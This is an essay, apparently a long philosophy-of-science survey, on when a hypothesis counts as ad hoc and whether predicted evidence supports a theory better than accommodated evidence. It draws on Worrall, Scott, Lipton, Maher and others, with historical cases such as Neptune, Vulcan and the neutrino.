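J. N. Delisle is supposed to have seen such a spot early in the eighteenth century. Giere imagines that Laplace had remembered Delisle's report but Fresnel had never heard of it. He thinks the spot would still have supported Fresnel's theory just as well, even though it was already known. He then imagines that Fresnel had secretly known of the report and designed his model to produce the spot. The judges, Giere argues, would have had every reason to think they had seen a good test, but they would have been wrong. The two cases have the same model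 and experimental result and differ only in how Fresnel arrived at the model.

In *Fitting your theory to the facts*, Howson (1990) replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. The experiment could have had other outcomes, some of which would have contradicted the hypothesis. But it makes no sense to speak of the chance that one particular outcome will refute a hypothesis whose content is already fixed.

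Howson also gave a counterexample. Suppose an urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone makes 1,000 draws, noting each ticket's colour and putting it back before the next draw. If 620 of the draws are black, she can conclude that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is within about three percentage points of 62 per cent. She used the draws to construct this hypothesis, and by ordinary statistical standards they support it very well. If data could never support a hypothesis constructed from them, nobody could learn what is in an urn by sampling it.

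Deborah Mayo's work helps explain why the urn differs from Fresnel's straight edge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that a hypothesis will fit "no matter what" can mean that it will fit whatever the data are, or that it will fit whether or not it is true. Mayo imagines a teacher who calculates the average of her students' scores on the SAT, an American school test. That average will fit the scores whatever they are, but a false claim about the average would not fit them.

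The urn is similar, because whatever the true proportion is, this way of estimating it gives a range that contains it about 95 times in 100. By contrast, a model designed to match the pattern behind a straight edge could easily be wrong about other kinds of diffraction. Giere's argument therefore has force in Fresnel's case, but it does not establish that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Both Fresnel and the person at the urn used data, so the use of data cannot be what separates the two cases.

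Votsis supports the point with a variation on Mayo's example. Suppose the teacher had first guessed an average of 1121 from her experience of such classes and then added up the scores. The scores would have fully confirmed her guess. The scores and the claim are the same in both cases, so Votsis argues that the scores must also support the claim when the teacher calculates it from them. Worrall replies that calculating an average demonstrates a result and does not test anything. He may be right that it is not a test, but a demonstration is surely an excellent reason to believe the result.

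### One point to set the line, another to test it

On Worrall's account, Howson can be right about the urn and we can still distrust hypotheses made to fit the data. Suppose a scientist proposes the general law y = kx, where k is a free parameter, meaning that the law does not fix its value. The scientist then measures y when x is 2 and gets 6, so k must be 3 and the specific law is y = 3x.

Leaving aside experimental error, the measurement proves the specific law if the general law is true. No support could be stronger. But the measurement gives no reason to accept the general law itself. Someone who instead believes that y = x + c can use the same measurement to show that c is 4, which gives y = x + 4. Both equations fit the point (2, 6) perfectly because each scientist used that point to set the constant.

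A second measurement, at x = 5, can decide between them. The equation y = 3x implies that y will be 15, whereas y = x + 4 implies 9. A result of 15 would support y = 3x and also the general law behind it, which could have failed this test. It would refute y = x + 4, and choosing a different c wouldn't save the law y = x + c, because no single value fits both points.

Worrall calls the support from (2, 6) conditional, because it depends on accepting the general law, and the support from (5, 15) unconditional. He finds the same pattern in optics. The wave theory does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits, and then use it to predict the pattern from a single slit. The two-slit fringes support the specific wavelength for anyone who already accepts the wave theory, and the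 single-slit pattern supports the theory itself. Similarly, the draws from the urn support the estimate of 62 per cent, provided that the mixture of tickets stays the same, but Worrall denies that they give any reason to believe that the mixture does stay the same.

The account also applies to the creationist who claims that God put the fossils in the rocks. If we assume that God created the world in 4004 BC essentially as it is now, the fossils show that he created it with fossils in it, but they give no reason to believe that he created it then. Worrall objects to treating the fossils as evidence for creationism, but not to using them to fill in its details.

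However, this comparison raises a problem for a historical account. The creationist and the physicist built their hypotheses in the same way, by taking a general theory and using data to fill in a detail. Yet the creationist's hypothesis is a standard example of an ad hoc rescue, while the physicist's is ordinary science. Worrall explains the difference by pointing out that the wave theory, unlike creationism, has independent evidence in its favor. If he is right, we can't tell whether a hypothesis is ad hoc in the pejorative sense just from how someone built it.

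Worrall argues that a general theory can also gain unconditional support from a fact that follows naturally from its central idea. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the sun and the Earth moves faster on a smaller orbit, the Earth will periodically overtake Mars, which will then seem to move backwards. Astronomers had known of this backward motion for centuries before Copernicus, but Worrall counts it as a genuine prediction of Copernicus's theory because Copernicus did not need to add anything special to obtain it.

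Worrall admits that the central idea does not strictly imply the backward motion. One could suppose that Mars moves on an epicycle that exactly cancels the effect whenever the Earth overtakes it. He dismisses this assumption as monstrous and regards the ordinary ones as natural. Votsis complains that Worrall says very little about what makes an assumption natural. This is a serious gap, because calling an auxiliary hypothesis natural comes close to saying that it is not ad hoc, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

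### What the theorist did and what the theory leaves open

Worrall has stated his view in two ways. In a 1978 slogan quoted by Carrier, he said that one cannot use the same fact twice, first to construct a theory and then to support it. This version concerns what the theorist did. The second concerns free parameters, and depends on whether anyone would need the fact to get from the general theory to the specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this test as whether a theorist "needed" the data, not whether the theorist used them.

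The two versions usually agree, but they differ when a theorist guesses a parameter correctly. Suppose a theorist who accepts y = kx guesses that k is 3 before anyone has measured anything. She has used neither (2, 6) nor (5, 15), so on the version about her actions both points support the general law. On the free-parameter version, the law still leaves k open despite her guess, so agreement with one of the points shows only that the law can be made to fit it. Worrall takes this second view, arguing that a lucky guess does not show that the general theory deserves any credit.

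In the opposite case, the general theory provides a reason why k must be 3, but a theorist misses it and works out k from the point (2, 6). That point cannot support the general theory if the theorist's actions matter, but it can if free parameters matter, because the theory already fixed k. Worrall says that the theorist has failed to notice how well the evidence supports the theory.

The two versions also disagree about Fresnel. Giere thinks the straight-edge pattern could not be part of a good test because it had constrained Fresnel's choice of model. Worrall says scientists took both this pattern and the bright spot as evidence for the general wave theory, and he thinks both follow naturally from the idea that light is a wave. So on Worrall's considered view, a fact that guided a theorist's work can still support the resulting theory unconditionally.

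The free-parameter version is a logical account. It concerns a relation between the evidence, the specific theory and the general theory, and one can examine all three without knowing who proposed anything. Worrall himself came to describe it this way. Worrall (2005), in *Confirmation*, is subtitled "two types, both logical not historical", and a year later he wrote that the bright spot "was, is, and forever shall be" a confirmation of Fresnel's theory. But his 2006 definition of unconditional support still requires that the specific theory "has been developed" independently of the evidence, which sounds like a condition on someone's past work.

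Carrier sees the same change in the whole school. Zahar first asked what a scientist had done, and by 1979 Gerard Radnitzky was asking only which facts a theory's design required. Carrier thinks this made the criterion neater but much less useful. It gives a clear answer for facts that nobody knew, which a theorist cannot have needed, and for measurements that set a parameter. It gives no clear answer for known facts that a theorist explains without setting any parameter, which Carrier finds the most interesting cases. Worrall could say that such a fact supports a theory if it follows naturally from the theory's central idea, but then the verdict depends on his unexplained notion of naturalness.

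### Two inventors of the same hypothesis

Musgrave raised the best-known objection to the heuristic view, which is that it makes support depend on who proposed the theory. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, a fact may support it as proposed by one but not as proposed by the other.

Votsis gives an example in which Zahar's criterion leads to a contradiction. Two scientists, F and G, belong to communities that have no contact with each other. Both propose y = 3x, and both know that y is 6 when x is 2 and 15 when x is 5. F set out to explain (5, 15) and calculated the coefficient 3 from it, while G did the same with (2, 6). By Zahar's criterion, F should say that (2, 6) supports the hypothesis and (5, 15) does not, and G should say the reverse. They cannot both be right, because the equation and the measurements are the same.

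A defender could say that evidence only ever supports a hypothesis as proposed by a particular person. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help a third scientist who reads both papers. She has one equation to accept or reject, and no reason to assess it differently in F's paper than in G's.

Alternatively, a fact could count as novel only if nobody who constructed the hypothesis was trying to explain it. Votsis replies that no one could check this, since it would require knowing the history of every such scientist in the universe. It would also mean that neither point supports the hypothesis, because F was trying to explain one and G the other. F would then lose evidence because of something G did in a place F had never heard of.

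Worrall replies that how scientists construct a theory depends on their research programme and is not a private matter. Scientists in rival programmes cannot arrive at the same specific theory, because each specific theory implies the core of its own programme, and the cores contradict each other. Scientists in the same programme face the same free parameters. F and G have therefore both shown that the general law needs one measurement to set k and then passes one test. Worrall thinks nothing else about the comparison matters. Votsis accuses him of ignoring the problem, since the account still gives conflicting answers about which measurement provides the unconditional support. This violates a principle Worrall accepts, that the same evidence gives the same theory the same confirmation.

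Votsis is right about the conflict, but the free-parameter version can avoid it by no longer assigning a separate role to each point. A law with one free parameter can be made to fit either point alone, but it could easily have failed to fit both. The two points together therefore support the law, regardless of which one someone used first. This agrees with the probabilistic approach, on which the probability of a hypothesis given two results does not depend on their order. F and G now get the same verdict, but only because the account no longer refers to what either of them did. Zahar cannot make a similar repair, because his criterion depends on what the theorist was trying to explain.

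Leplin's objection that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on a theory's standing therefore counts against Zahar's criterion but not against the free-parameter version. Worrall insists that nobody needs to read a scientist's diaries to find out which parameters a programme leaves open.

Giere would answer Leplin differently. He accepts that it matters what Fresnel knew and used, but denies that this brings psychology into the assessment of evidence, because such facts affect the physical probability that a test will expose a false model. Similarly, a teacher who learns that a student saw the exam questions in advance will think less of a perfect paper. But an exam is meant to assess the student, and Leplin could say that Fresnel's secret knowledge would likewise be evidence about Fresnel, whereas the judges wanted to know about diffraction.

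Roger White accepts that the evidence is partly about the theorist but argues that it still bears on the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares a theorist to an archer. If her theory fits a fact she did not design it to fit, that is evidence that her methods aim reliably at the truth, and so a reason to trust the rest of the theory. On White's view, how she built the theory matters because it indicates how reliable she is, and building a theory to fit the data is not a defect in the theory itself.

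## The view that it depends on the proposer's motive

In everyday use, a hypothesis is ad hoc if someone added it to save a theory. In *Moving Too Fast* (2011), Sarah Scott gives a strict version of this view, which she finds in Hempel and calls the "No Other Motivations" thesis. On this thesis, a scientist adopts a hypothesis ad hoc if and only if her sole motive is to save a cherished theory from evidence that seems to count against it.

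Scott rejects the view that ad hocness depends on the proposer's motive because of a case with two collaborators, Kevin and Brian. They have read the same articles, accept the same theories, and together introduce a hypothesis that reconciles their theory with awkward new evidence. Brian does it because the President likes the theory and will fund any project that saves it. Kevin does it because he sees that the hypothesis predicts further phenomena. If this view were right, their hypothesis would have to be ad hoc for Brian but not for Kevin, or "sort of" ad hoc, or ad hoc until Brian notices the predictions. Scott finds none of these acceptable.

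Kevin and Brian differ in more than their motives, because Kevin knows about predictions that Brian has missed. But suppose Brian knows about them too and doesn't care. The two men then have the same reasons available for accepting the hypothesis, and it is even harder to see why Brian's interest in the money should count against it.

### From motives to acts

Scott considers a reply borrowed from ethics. Some moral philosophers think a person's motive affects whether an action is right, even if its results are good. One might likewise say that Kevin is justified in believing the hypothesis and Brian is not, because only Kevin acted for the right reason. Scott answers that whether someone is justified in believing a hypothesis is a separate question from whether accepting it was a permissible step in scientific method. She compares scientists to mechanics in a good garage, some of whom use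 the diagnostic computer only because the boss pays them more for it, but who repair the cars just as well as the others.

Her answer removes motive from the assessment but still treats ad hocness as a property of something a person does. Whether a proposition is true, and how probable the evidence makes it, does not depend on who asserts it. But accepting or defending a proposition is an act by a particular person at a particular time, and it can be hasty, stubborn or dishonest even if the proposition is true. A witness who swears to something he did not see does wrong even if it happened. The everyday view is most plausible when applied to such acts, or to a policy of defending a theory that is carried out through many of them.

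Popper's best-known rule against saving theories is about conduct in this sense. Lakatos explains in his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) that Henri Poincaré and others thought scientists could decide to keep a successful theory whatever happened, and use auxiliary hypotheses to deal with any anomalies. Popper called these devices "conventionalist stratagems". Since using them breaks no rule of logic, he proposed that scientists should resolve not to use them. Bamford quotes his remark that someone who evades a refutation by denying that a black swan is a swan, or that it is black, "would usually be dishonest", which is a charge against the person rather than the hypothesis.

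### An excuse for every result

To find out whether someone is following such a policy, one has to ask what they would have done if the evidence had been different. Suppose the council tells Anna that Mill Street was open on Tuesday. She suggests a burst water main, and when the water company denies it, she suggests that the driver fell ill. If she would have found an excuse for any delay, the buses' actual performance does not affect whether she keeps her belief.

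In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, Boudry (2013) collects examples of such reasoning from pseudoscience. Some parapsychologists explain failed experiments by "catapsi", a kind of static from sceptical observers that cancels out psychic powers. Others claim that experimental errors stimulate those powers, which would explain why badly controlled experiments give better results. With these ideas they can account for any number of negative results. But the results are also what one would expect if psychic powers did not exist and the successes came from deception and careless experiments.

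Boudry also looks at when people use an excuse. When a prediction based on a client's date of birth fails, an astrologer says that the positions of the stars at conception matter too, but he never mentions conception when his predictions succeed. Boudry finds the same inconsistency in Freud, who appealed to inherited memories of ancient traumas when a patient had not had the traumas his theory required. In another case, Freud blamed a patient's neurosis on the lack of a threatening father and did not consider whether inherited memory could have made up for it. This kind of inconsistency only becomes visible over several occasions. It is a fault in how someone uses a claim, since another astrologer could take conception into account every time.

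Yet even Boudry does not define ad hocness by motive. He considers a move ad hoc if it explains away particular anomalies without offering an independent prediction or other explanatory gain. He finds it more suspect if nothing limits its use, or if its users ignore it when it does not suit them. He considers it strictly inaccurate to reject a move because its author "just hates to give up his pet theory", but he accepts this as shorthand for saying that there is no apparent good reason for the move.

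A scientist can defend a theory endlessly without proposing bad hypotheses. Lakatos imagines a Newtonian who explains a planet's odd path by the pull of an unseen planet. When astronomers fail to find it, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite sent to check finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each hypothesis is testable, and each would have been a triumph for Newton's theory if the test had succeeded. A critic who examined them one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. But if another satellite did find a magnetic field, the Newtonian's unwillingness to give up the theory would not make the field any less real.

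### Accepting one explanation among many

A scientist who accepts evidence that conflicts with her theory can give up the theory, accept a new hypothesis that removes the conflict, or admit the conflict and wait. On Scott's own account, only accepting a new hypothesis can be ad hoc.

Let T<sub>c</sub> be the core of the theory, E the troublesome evidence and H the new hypothesis. The scientist first removes the auxiliary hypotheses that conflict with E or H, given the core, and is left with a set X. Accepting H is ad hoc if T<sub>c</sub>, X and E together entail neither H nor that H has a high objective probability. In that case the theory and the evidence allow other explanations, and choosing H is arbitrary.

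Scott's main example is Franciscus Linus, a seventeenth-century scholar who denied that a vacuum could exist. When experimenters stood a tube of mercury in a pool of mercury, an apparently empty space formed at the top of the tube. Linus claimed that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled this space and held the mercury up. But air might have entered through tiny holes in the glass, or the mercury might have given off a vapour. Nothing in Linus's theory or in the observation favoured the funiculus over these alternatives, so Scott thinks he should have waited. If he had said only that something made the space look empty, she would not call this ad hoc, because he would in effect have been admitting that he did not know the explanation.

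Scott's account reverses Popper's verdicts on the bus, because Scott objects to accepting a hypothesis too soon, while Popper objects to one that nobody can test. For Scott, Anna's traceless hindrance is not ad hoc, since the late bus and the company's punctuality together entail it. Accepting the specific claim about roadworks in Mill Street before checking it is ad hoc, because many other things could have delayed the bus.

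Scott's definition does not consider motive, so Kevin and Brian get the same verdict. Anna and Ben get different verdicts because of what they believe, not what they want. The definition does not apply to Ben because he has no theory about the company for the late bus to threaten. This is odd, because if Ben also accepts the roadworks hypothesis without checking, he is being just as hasty as Anna.

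The rule for choosing X causes a more technical problem. Scott says that when several auxiliaries jointly conflict with the core and the evidence, the scientist must remove all of them, since keeping only some would be arbitrary. Astronomers calculated where Uranus should be by assuming that there was no further planet and that Jupiter and Saturn had certain masses. If scientists remove all these assumptions, Newton's laws and the observed path of Uranus no longer entail that there is another planet. Applied strictly, the rule seems to make it ad hoc to accept Neptune, which is Scott's own example of a proper modification. She could let scientists keep the auxiliaries that have good independent support, but she would then have to say how much support is enough.

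### Neptune and Vulcan

Two of Le Verrier's proposals come close to a controlled test of the motivational view. In the first, he used the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

In 1859, Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was rotating about 38 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory implied. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. Astronomers later revised the discrepancy to about 43 arcseconds, and Einstein explained it in 1915.

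Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile Newton's theory with a known planet's orbit, and he was right about Neptune but wrong about Vulcan. Knowing his motive would not have helped anyone in 1860 guess which proposal was true. This does not refute the motivational view, because an ad hoc hypothesis can be true, and a defender could say that both proposals were ad hoc and one happened to be right. But that would contradict the astronomers of the 1840s, who, as Schindler points out, did not regard Neptune as ad hoc. Scott counts neither proposal as ad hoc.

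The relevant difference between the two planets was that a faint planet beyond Uranus could easily have escaped notice, while a planet inside Mercury's orbit should have been visible during eclipses or when it crossed the face of the sun. According to Boudry, astronomers quickly gave up Vulcan, mainly because nobody could explain why it should be invisible. "Quickly" is an exaggeration, since two American astronomers still claimed to have seen it during the eclipse of 1878. But the defence of Newton's theory did have limits, and in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the law of gravitation itself, so that the force would depend on distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2.

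Bamford doubts that Neptune was proposed to rescue Newton's law. Astronomers in the 1840s knew little about the region beyond Uranus and so had assumed it was empty only for convenience. When their calculations failed, this was the obvious assumption to question, and few of them thought Newton's law was in danger. If this is right, Le Verrier was more like Ben than Anna, because he wanted to know what was disturbing Uranus. He would have done the same calculation if he had been worried about Newton's law, so we cannot tell his motive from the calculation.

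### Pauli's neutrino

The neutrino is a clearer case of a rescue. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else left the nucleus, all the electrons from one kind of decay should have the same energy, but James Chadwick found in 1914 that their energies vary continuously. Niels Bohr came to think physicists would have to give up the conservation of energy in individual decays. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen neutral particle carries off the missing energy. He called this a "desperate remedy" and doubted that anyone could detect the particle. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956.

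Lakatos writes that Pauli devised the neutrino theory to save the conservation of energy. If that motive made a hypothesis defective, this one would have been defective from the start. But the theory also resolved a separate puzzle about the nitrogen nucleus, and it implied that the energies of the emitted electrons have a sharp upper limit, which experiments in 1934 supported. Physicists could therefore test the hypothesis long before they could detect the particle, whatever Pauli thought about its detectability.

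Bohr was not neutral either. In 1924 he had co-authored a theory in which energy is conserved only on average, and he remained attached to that idea after physicists abandoned the theory. A physicist in 1932 who discounted Pauli's proposal because of Pauli's motive would have had to discount Bohr's too, and would have been no closer to knowing what happens in beta decay.

The neutrino's detection in 1956 does not show that it was unreasonable to doubt the particle in the 1930s. Enrico Fermi's 1933–34 theory of beta decay relied on the neutrino, but data from the most closely studied radioactive source contradicted the theory. Nor does the case show that stubbornly defending a hypothesis works, because Pauli did not do so. He kept a 1931 lecture on the particle out of print because he felt unsure about it, and he published the idea only after a conference in 1933. In Scott's terms, he considered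 the hypothesis without accepting it, so nothing he did could count as ad hoc, however much he wanted to save the law.

### Why a science may need stubborn people

Even Popper did not want scientists to give up a theory at the first setback. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume he writes that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how much their theory can do.

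Paul Feyerabend defends this tenacity at greater length in the same volume. Scientists can improve a theory until it explains the very facts that once contradicted it. Experiments can also mislead. When Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, he obtained a result that physicists took about twenty-five years to explain satisfactorily. And testing a new theory often depends on other sciences that are not yet developed enough. Testing Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope, for example, required knowledge of how telescopes and the human eye work, which nobody could expect to arrive at the same time as the theory. Feyerabend adds an argument from Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a theory provides the standards by which scientists judge success and failure, so they lose their common basis for rational discussion if they abandon it too soon.

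Feyerabend thinks scientists need to develop rival theories as well as show tenacity, because a rival can make an old theory's difficulties more obvious and offer a way to solve them. Lakatos limits tenacity differently, by applying it to research programmes rather than single theories.

Philip Kitcher extended the argument to a community's division of labour in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In an invented example, ten chemists can work on either of two approaches to a problem. The better approach has a 60 per cent chance of success if all ten work on it and 58 per cent if nine do, while the other has a 10 per cent chance with one chemist. If the two chances are independent, sending one chemist to the weaker approach raises the community's chance of at least one success from 60 to 62.2 per cent, since 1 − 0.42 × 0.90 = 0.622. But if each chemist chooses the more promising approach,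 nobody will work on the other. Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives, such as the desire for fame, can produce a better division. The wish to save an old theory could have the same effect.

This is a good reason not to treat such a wish as a vice in every scientist who has it, but it doesn't justify believing what the scientist proposes, since the weaker approach still has only a 10 per cent chance. It also doesn't support the astrologer who brings up the moment of conception only when his predictions fail, because he is not developing his theory.

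### What a defender can protect

Bamford argues that the idea of helping a theory to "avoid" a refutation is incoherent. To refute a theory is to prove it false, so a true theory has no refutation to avoid. Once someone has refuted a false theory, nothing its defenders do can undo the proof. If an argument against a theory fails to prove it false, the argument was never a refutation.

Popper claimed that Marx's followers had immunised his theory of revolution by reinterpreting it after the Russian Revolution. Bamford replies that immunising a theory would protect that same theory, whereas Marx's followers had in effect replaced theirs with a different one. If the events in Russia refuted the original, they still do. A dogmatic person can protect their belief in a theory, for instance by refusing to look at arguments against it, but someone more open-minded can still examine those arguments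 and find that they refute the theory.

Popper could answer that he often used "refutation" in a weaker sense, since he thought scientists might later revise even the observations that count against a theory. Bamford responds that if scientists reinstate a theory refuted in this sense, its refutation has been reversed rather than avoided. He is right about Popper's wording, but the rule can be reworded to forbid scientists from ignoring or misdescribing evidence against their theories. In that form it is plainly a rule for people, and it avoids the mixture of psychology and method that Bamford objects to in Popper's definition of an ad hoc hypothesis.

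Grünbaum made a similar distinction about Freud. Popper had called psychoanalysis unfalsifiable, but Grünbaum maintained that the theory was falsifiable and its defenders were evasive. Boudry thinks it is sometimes hard to separate a theory from its defenders' evasions. Many parapsychologists regard the elusiveness of psychic powers as a central part of their theory, so when they use it to explain a failed experiment, it is unclear whether they are evading the evidence or applying the theory. But if a theory itself contains an excuse for every failure, critics can fault its content for ruling nothing out, without mentioning anyone's motives.

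If the theory is not at fault in this way, the criticism applies only to the person defending it. The neighbour can fairly criticise Anna for accepting the roadworks hypothesis before ringing the council, and for always having an excuse ready when the bus is late. He can also stop treating her confidence in the company as a sign that its buses are punctual, since she would be just as confident if they were not. None of this changes the probability that workers closed Mill Street on Tuesday, given the late bus and whatever else he knows about the road.

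## The view that history is evidence of a hidden fault

The neighbour could ignore Anna's motives if he knew everything relevant about Mill Street, but usually he doesn't. If people who badly want to defend a bus company tend to come up with worse explanations than other people do, and he knows that Anna is one of them, he has some evidence about her explanation before he examines it. On this symptomatic account, her motive is a sign that the explanation may have a fault, but the motive isn't itself the fault.

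Philosophers have developed this account mainly by asking whether a result supports a theory better when the theorist predicted it than when she built the theory to fit it. Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* distinguishes two ways of answering yes. On the intrinsic version, predicted evidence is better in itself, while on the symptomatic version, a successful prediction is a sign that the theory has another good property that is hard to see, such as simplicity.

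Few philosophers defend the intrinsic version, on which the origin of a hypothesis matters in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that no current theory of justification can explain why it would. Those theories hold that perception or coherence justifies our beliefs about the world, and neither includes facts about how someone designed a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White considers the symptomatic version, on which the origin is evidence of some hidden property, uncontroversial. Its defenders disagree about what that property is.

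### A motive to force the theory

Peter Lipton thought that people who know which answer they need are likely to force a theory towards it, which he called "fudging". In *Cambridge Contributions*, Lipton (1998) first rejects two popular arguments for preferring predictions. One is that a theory built to fit the data is ad hoc and therefore poorly supported. Lipton replies that if "ad hoc" just means "purpose-built", calling the theory ad hoc only repeats that it was built to fit the data, and if it means "poorly supported", the argument assumes its conclusion.

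The other argument, like Giere's, is that only a prediction tests a theory. Lipton replies, much as Howson does, that only a scientist who makes a prediction risks embarrassment, but different data would have contradicted the theory whether or not anyone had predicted the result.

Lipton's own argument starts from the fact that scientists want a theory to be simple and also to cover many different facts. Either is easy to achieve alone. An encyclopedia covers plenty of facts, and a theory that doesn't have to fit any facts can be as simple as its author likes. Someone who has to make a theory fit awkward results may complicate it, perhaps without noticing. A predictor has no motive to do this, because she doesn't know what result the complication would have to produce. She will use the simplest version of her theory, and if the prediction succeeds, the theory is both simple and accurate.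 Lipton compares her to a doctor in a double-blind drug trial, whose judgement is more reliable because he doesn't know which patients took the drug.

The argument applies directly to rescues, since the defender of a threatened theory knows exactly what the repair must achieve. It is limited, however, because a predictor may already have forced her theory to fit older results, even though she has no motive to force it towards the result she predicts. Lipton also says little about what forcing is. Schindler finds only brief remarks, such as that a forced theory is less unified and more like an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unrelated claims. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connect the idea with overfitting, in which a model fits the errors in its data.

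The main objection is that scientists can see an ugly complication in a theory without knowing why the author put it there. Chemists did not need to know anyone's motives to find it strange that phlogiston should have negative weight. Lipton answers that the support a theory has may differ from the support a scientist thinks it has. Someone who has forced a theory to fit the data may sincerely believe that the result is natural, and so rate it too highly. If she knows that she had the data in front of her while she worked, she and her colleagues have a reason to check her judgement. This is a good answer, but it makes history useful only to the extent that people are poor judges of content.

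### Ninety-nine tosses of a coin

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, looks for the hidden property in the method that produced the hypothesis. He first answers an argument, which he attributes to Hempel and others, that the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E depends only on H and E, so it cannot matter which came first. Maher accepts the premise but points out that we may also know O, that the theorist already had E when she proposed H. Probability theory allows P(H | E & not-O) to be higher than P(H | E & O).

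He then describes two versions of an experiment with an apparently normal coin. In the first, a subject watches 99 tosses, which come out in no obvious order. When asked for the results of the first 100 tosses, he recites the 99 he has seen and adds that the next will be heads. In the second, a subject writes down all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out exactly as she wrote. Both subjects have asserted the same hypothesis, and the same 99 results agree with it. But people Maher asked put the first subject's chance of being right about the last toss at about one half, and the second's at close to one.

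We can reconstruct their reasoning by supposing that each subject either has a perfectly reliable method or is guessing. Let r be the probability that the subject's method is reliable. The probability that the last toss will be heads, as the subject says, is then r + (1 − r) × ½. Anyone can recite results they have seen, so the first subject has given us no reason to raise r, and the probability of heads stays near one half. If the second subject were guessing, her chance of getting 99 tosses right would have been (½)<sup>99</sup>, or about one in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Even if we had started by giving her one chance in a billion of having a reliable method, her having one would now be about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as probable as luck. So r is almost one, and we should expect heads.

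Maher finds the same pattern in the history of chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleyev arranged the 62 elements in his table of 1871 by atomic weight, saw that their properties recurred, and predicted three new elements to fill gaps in the table. Chemists were sceptical at first. After two of the three had been discovered, they expected the third too, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal without waiting for it. Maher argues that two more elements on top of 62 could not have justified this change in confidence unless the successes showed that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method. Eric Scerri and Worrall deny that the timing of the discoveries played an important part in chemists' acceptance of the table.

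On Maher's account, prediction has this advantage only while we are unsure about the subject's method. If we were certain that he was guessing, we would give him a one-half chance of being right about the last toss, whether he had recited the first 99 results or predicted them. If we were certain that his method was perfect, we would trust him completely in either case.

Marc Lange objected by changing the sequence. Suppose that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails, and that both subjects say the alternation will continue. We would now trust them about equally, although one predicted the results and the other saw them first. Lange concludes that our trust depends on whether the hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction. In a jumbled sequence, the first 99 results are no guide to the next unless something connects them, and the predictor's success is evidence that something does. In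 the alternating sequence, everyone can see a connection. Lange's objection counts against Maher's explanation but not against the symptomatic account, because it replaces one hidden property with another. It also shows that a hypothesis's history loses its value as evidence when the property is no longer hidden.

David Harker doubts that the coin example resembles science. Schindler, reporting this doubt, notes that coin tosses are inherently unpredictable, whereas the phenomena that scientific theories predict are not. The example probably does exaggerate the difference. The first subject offers a list and a guess, but Anna offers a cause for the delay, and a cause can be plausible whatever we think of her method. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, regards Maher's view as a less well formulated version of his own.

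### Evidence about the theorist

White compares the theorist to an archer because a theorist's skill or intentions can explain why she chose a theory that entails a certain result. They cannot explain why the theory entails it, since that is a matter of logic. Perhaps she designed the theory to entail the result, or her way of choosing theories gives her a good chance of reaching the truth. Her choice is evidence of good aim only if she did not design the theory to fit, since a poor theorist could also have designed one that fits.

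This gives us a reason to trust a predictor more than we otherwise would, but no reason to trust an accommodator less. The accommodator may be an excellent theorist who has not yet had a chance to prove it. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, calls an argument for prediction negative if it rests on the faults of accommodation, and positive if it rests on the merits that a successful prediction reveals. Lipton's argument is negative and White's is positive. Calling Anna's hypothesis ad hoc is a complaint against it, and only a negative argument can support that complaint.

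White's argument also has to allow for the number of archers. Syrjänen points out that many people in a competitive field try out theories over a long period, and he argues that this weakens the inference from a successful prediction to a true theory. It also weakens the inference to a reliable theorist. If a thousand careless archers each have one chance in a hundred of hitting the target, about ten will hit it. A hit is still some evidence of skill, but its strength depends on how many careless archers are shooting. White could reply that luck is a poor explanation of repeated hits, but someone who has proposed a single repair has not had the chance to score many.

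In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Barnes argues that we should ask on what basis a theorist endorses her theory, not how she built it. In his sense, a scientist endorses a theory when she publicly gives it a probability at least as high as the evaluator's, and high enough for her to deserve credit if it later succeeds. He counts a consequence of the theory as novel if her endorsement isn't based on having observed it, even if she had it in mind when she invented the theory.

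If Anna finds the council's notice on Monday and announces that Tuesday's bus will be twenty minutes late, her neighbour can infer before the bus is due that she has some reason for saying so. When it arrives at 8:30, he has evidence that her reason was a good one. Barnes thinks a successful prediction has both effects. If Anna instead blames roadworks only after the bus is late, she gives her neighbour no sign that she has any reason beyond the delay itself.

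Barnes also explains why people are suspicious of accommodators. Some scientists, whom he calls "unvirtuous", endorse a theory more strongly than their evidence allows, perhaps because others expect them to support it. People can protect themselves by giving less weight to accommodated evidence. But he argues that prediction has an advantage over accommodation even when everyone's endorsements match their evidence and background beliefs, because a successful prediction confirms the beliefs that led to it.

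But this advantage exists only for people who treat other people's opinions as evidence. Once the neighbour has read the council's notice, he no longer needs Anna's word. Keynes would say that the notice was what mattered all along, and that her forecast was only a sign that she had seen something like it. Barnes could reply that few people can examine every reason behind a scientist's opinion. That is true, so his account is more useful to outsiders than to experts who know the reasons.

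### An invented example

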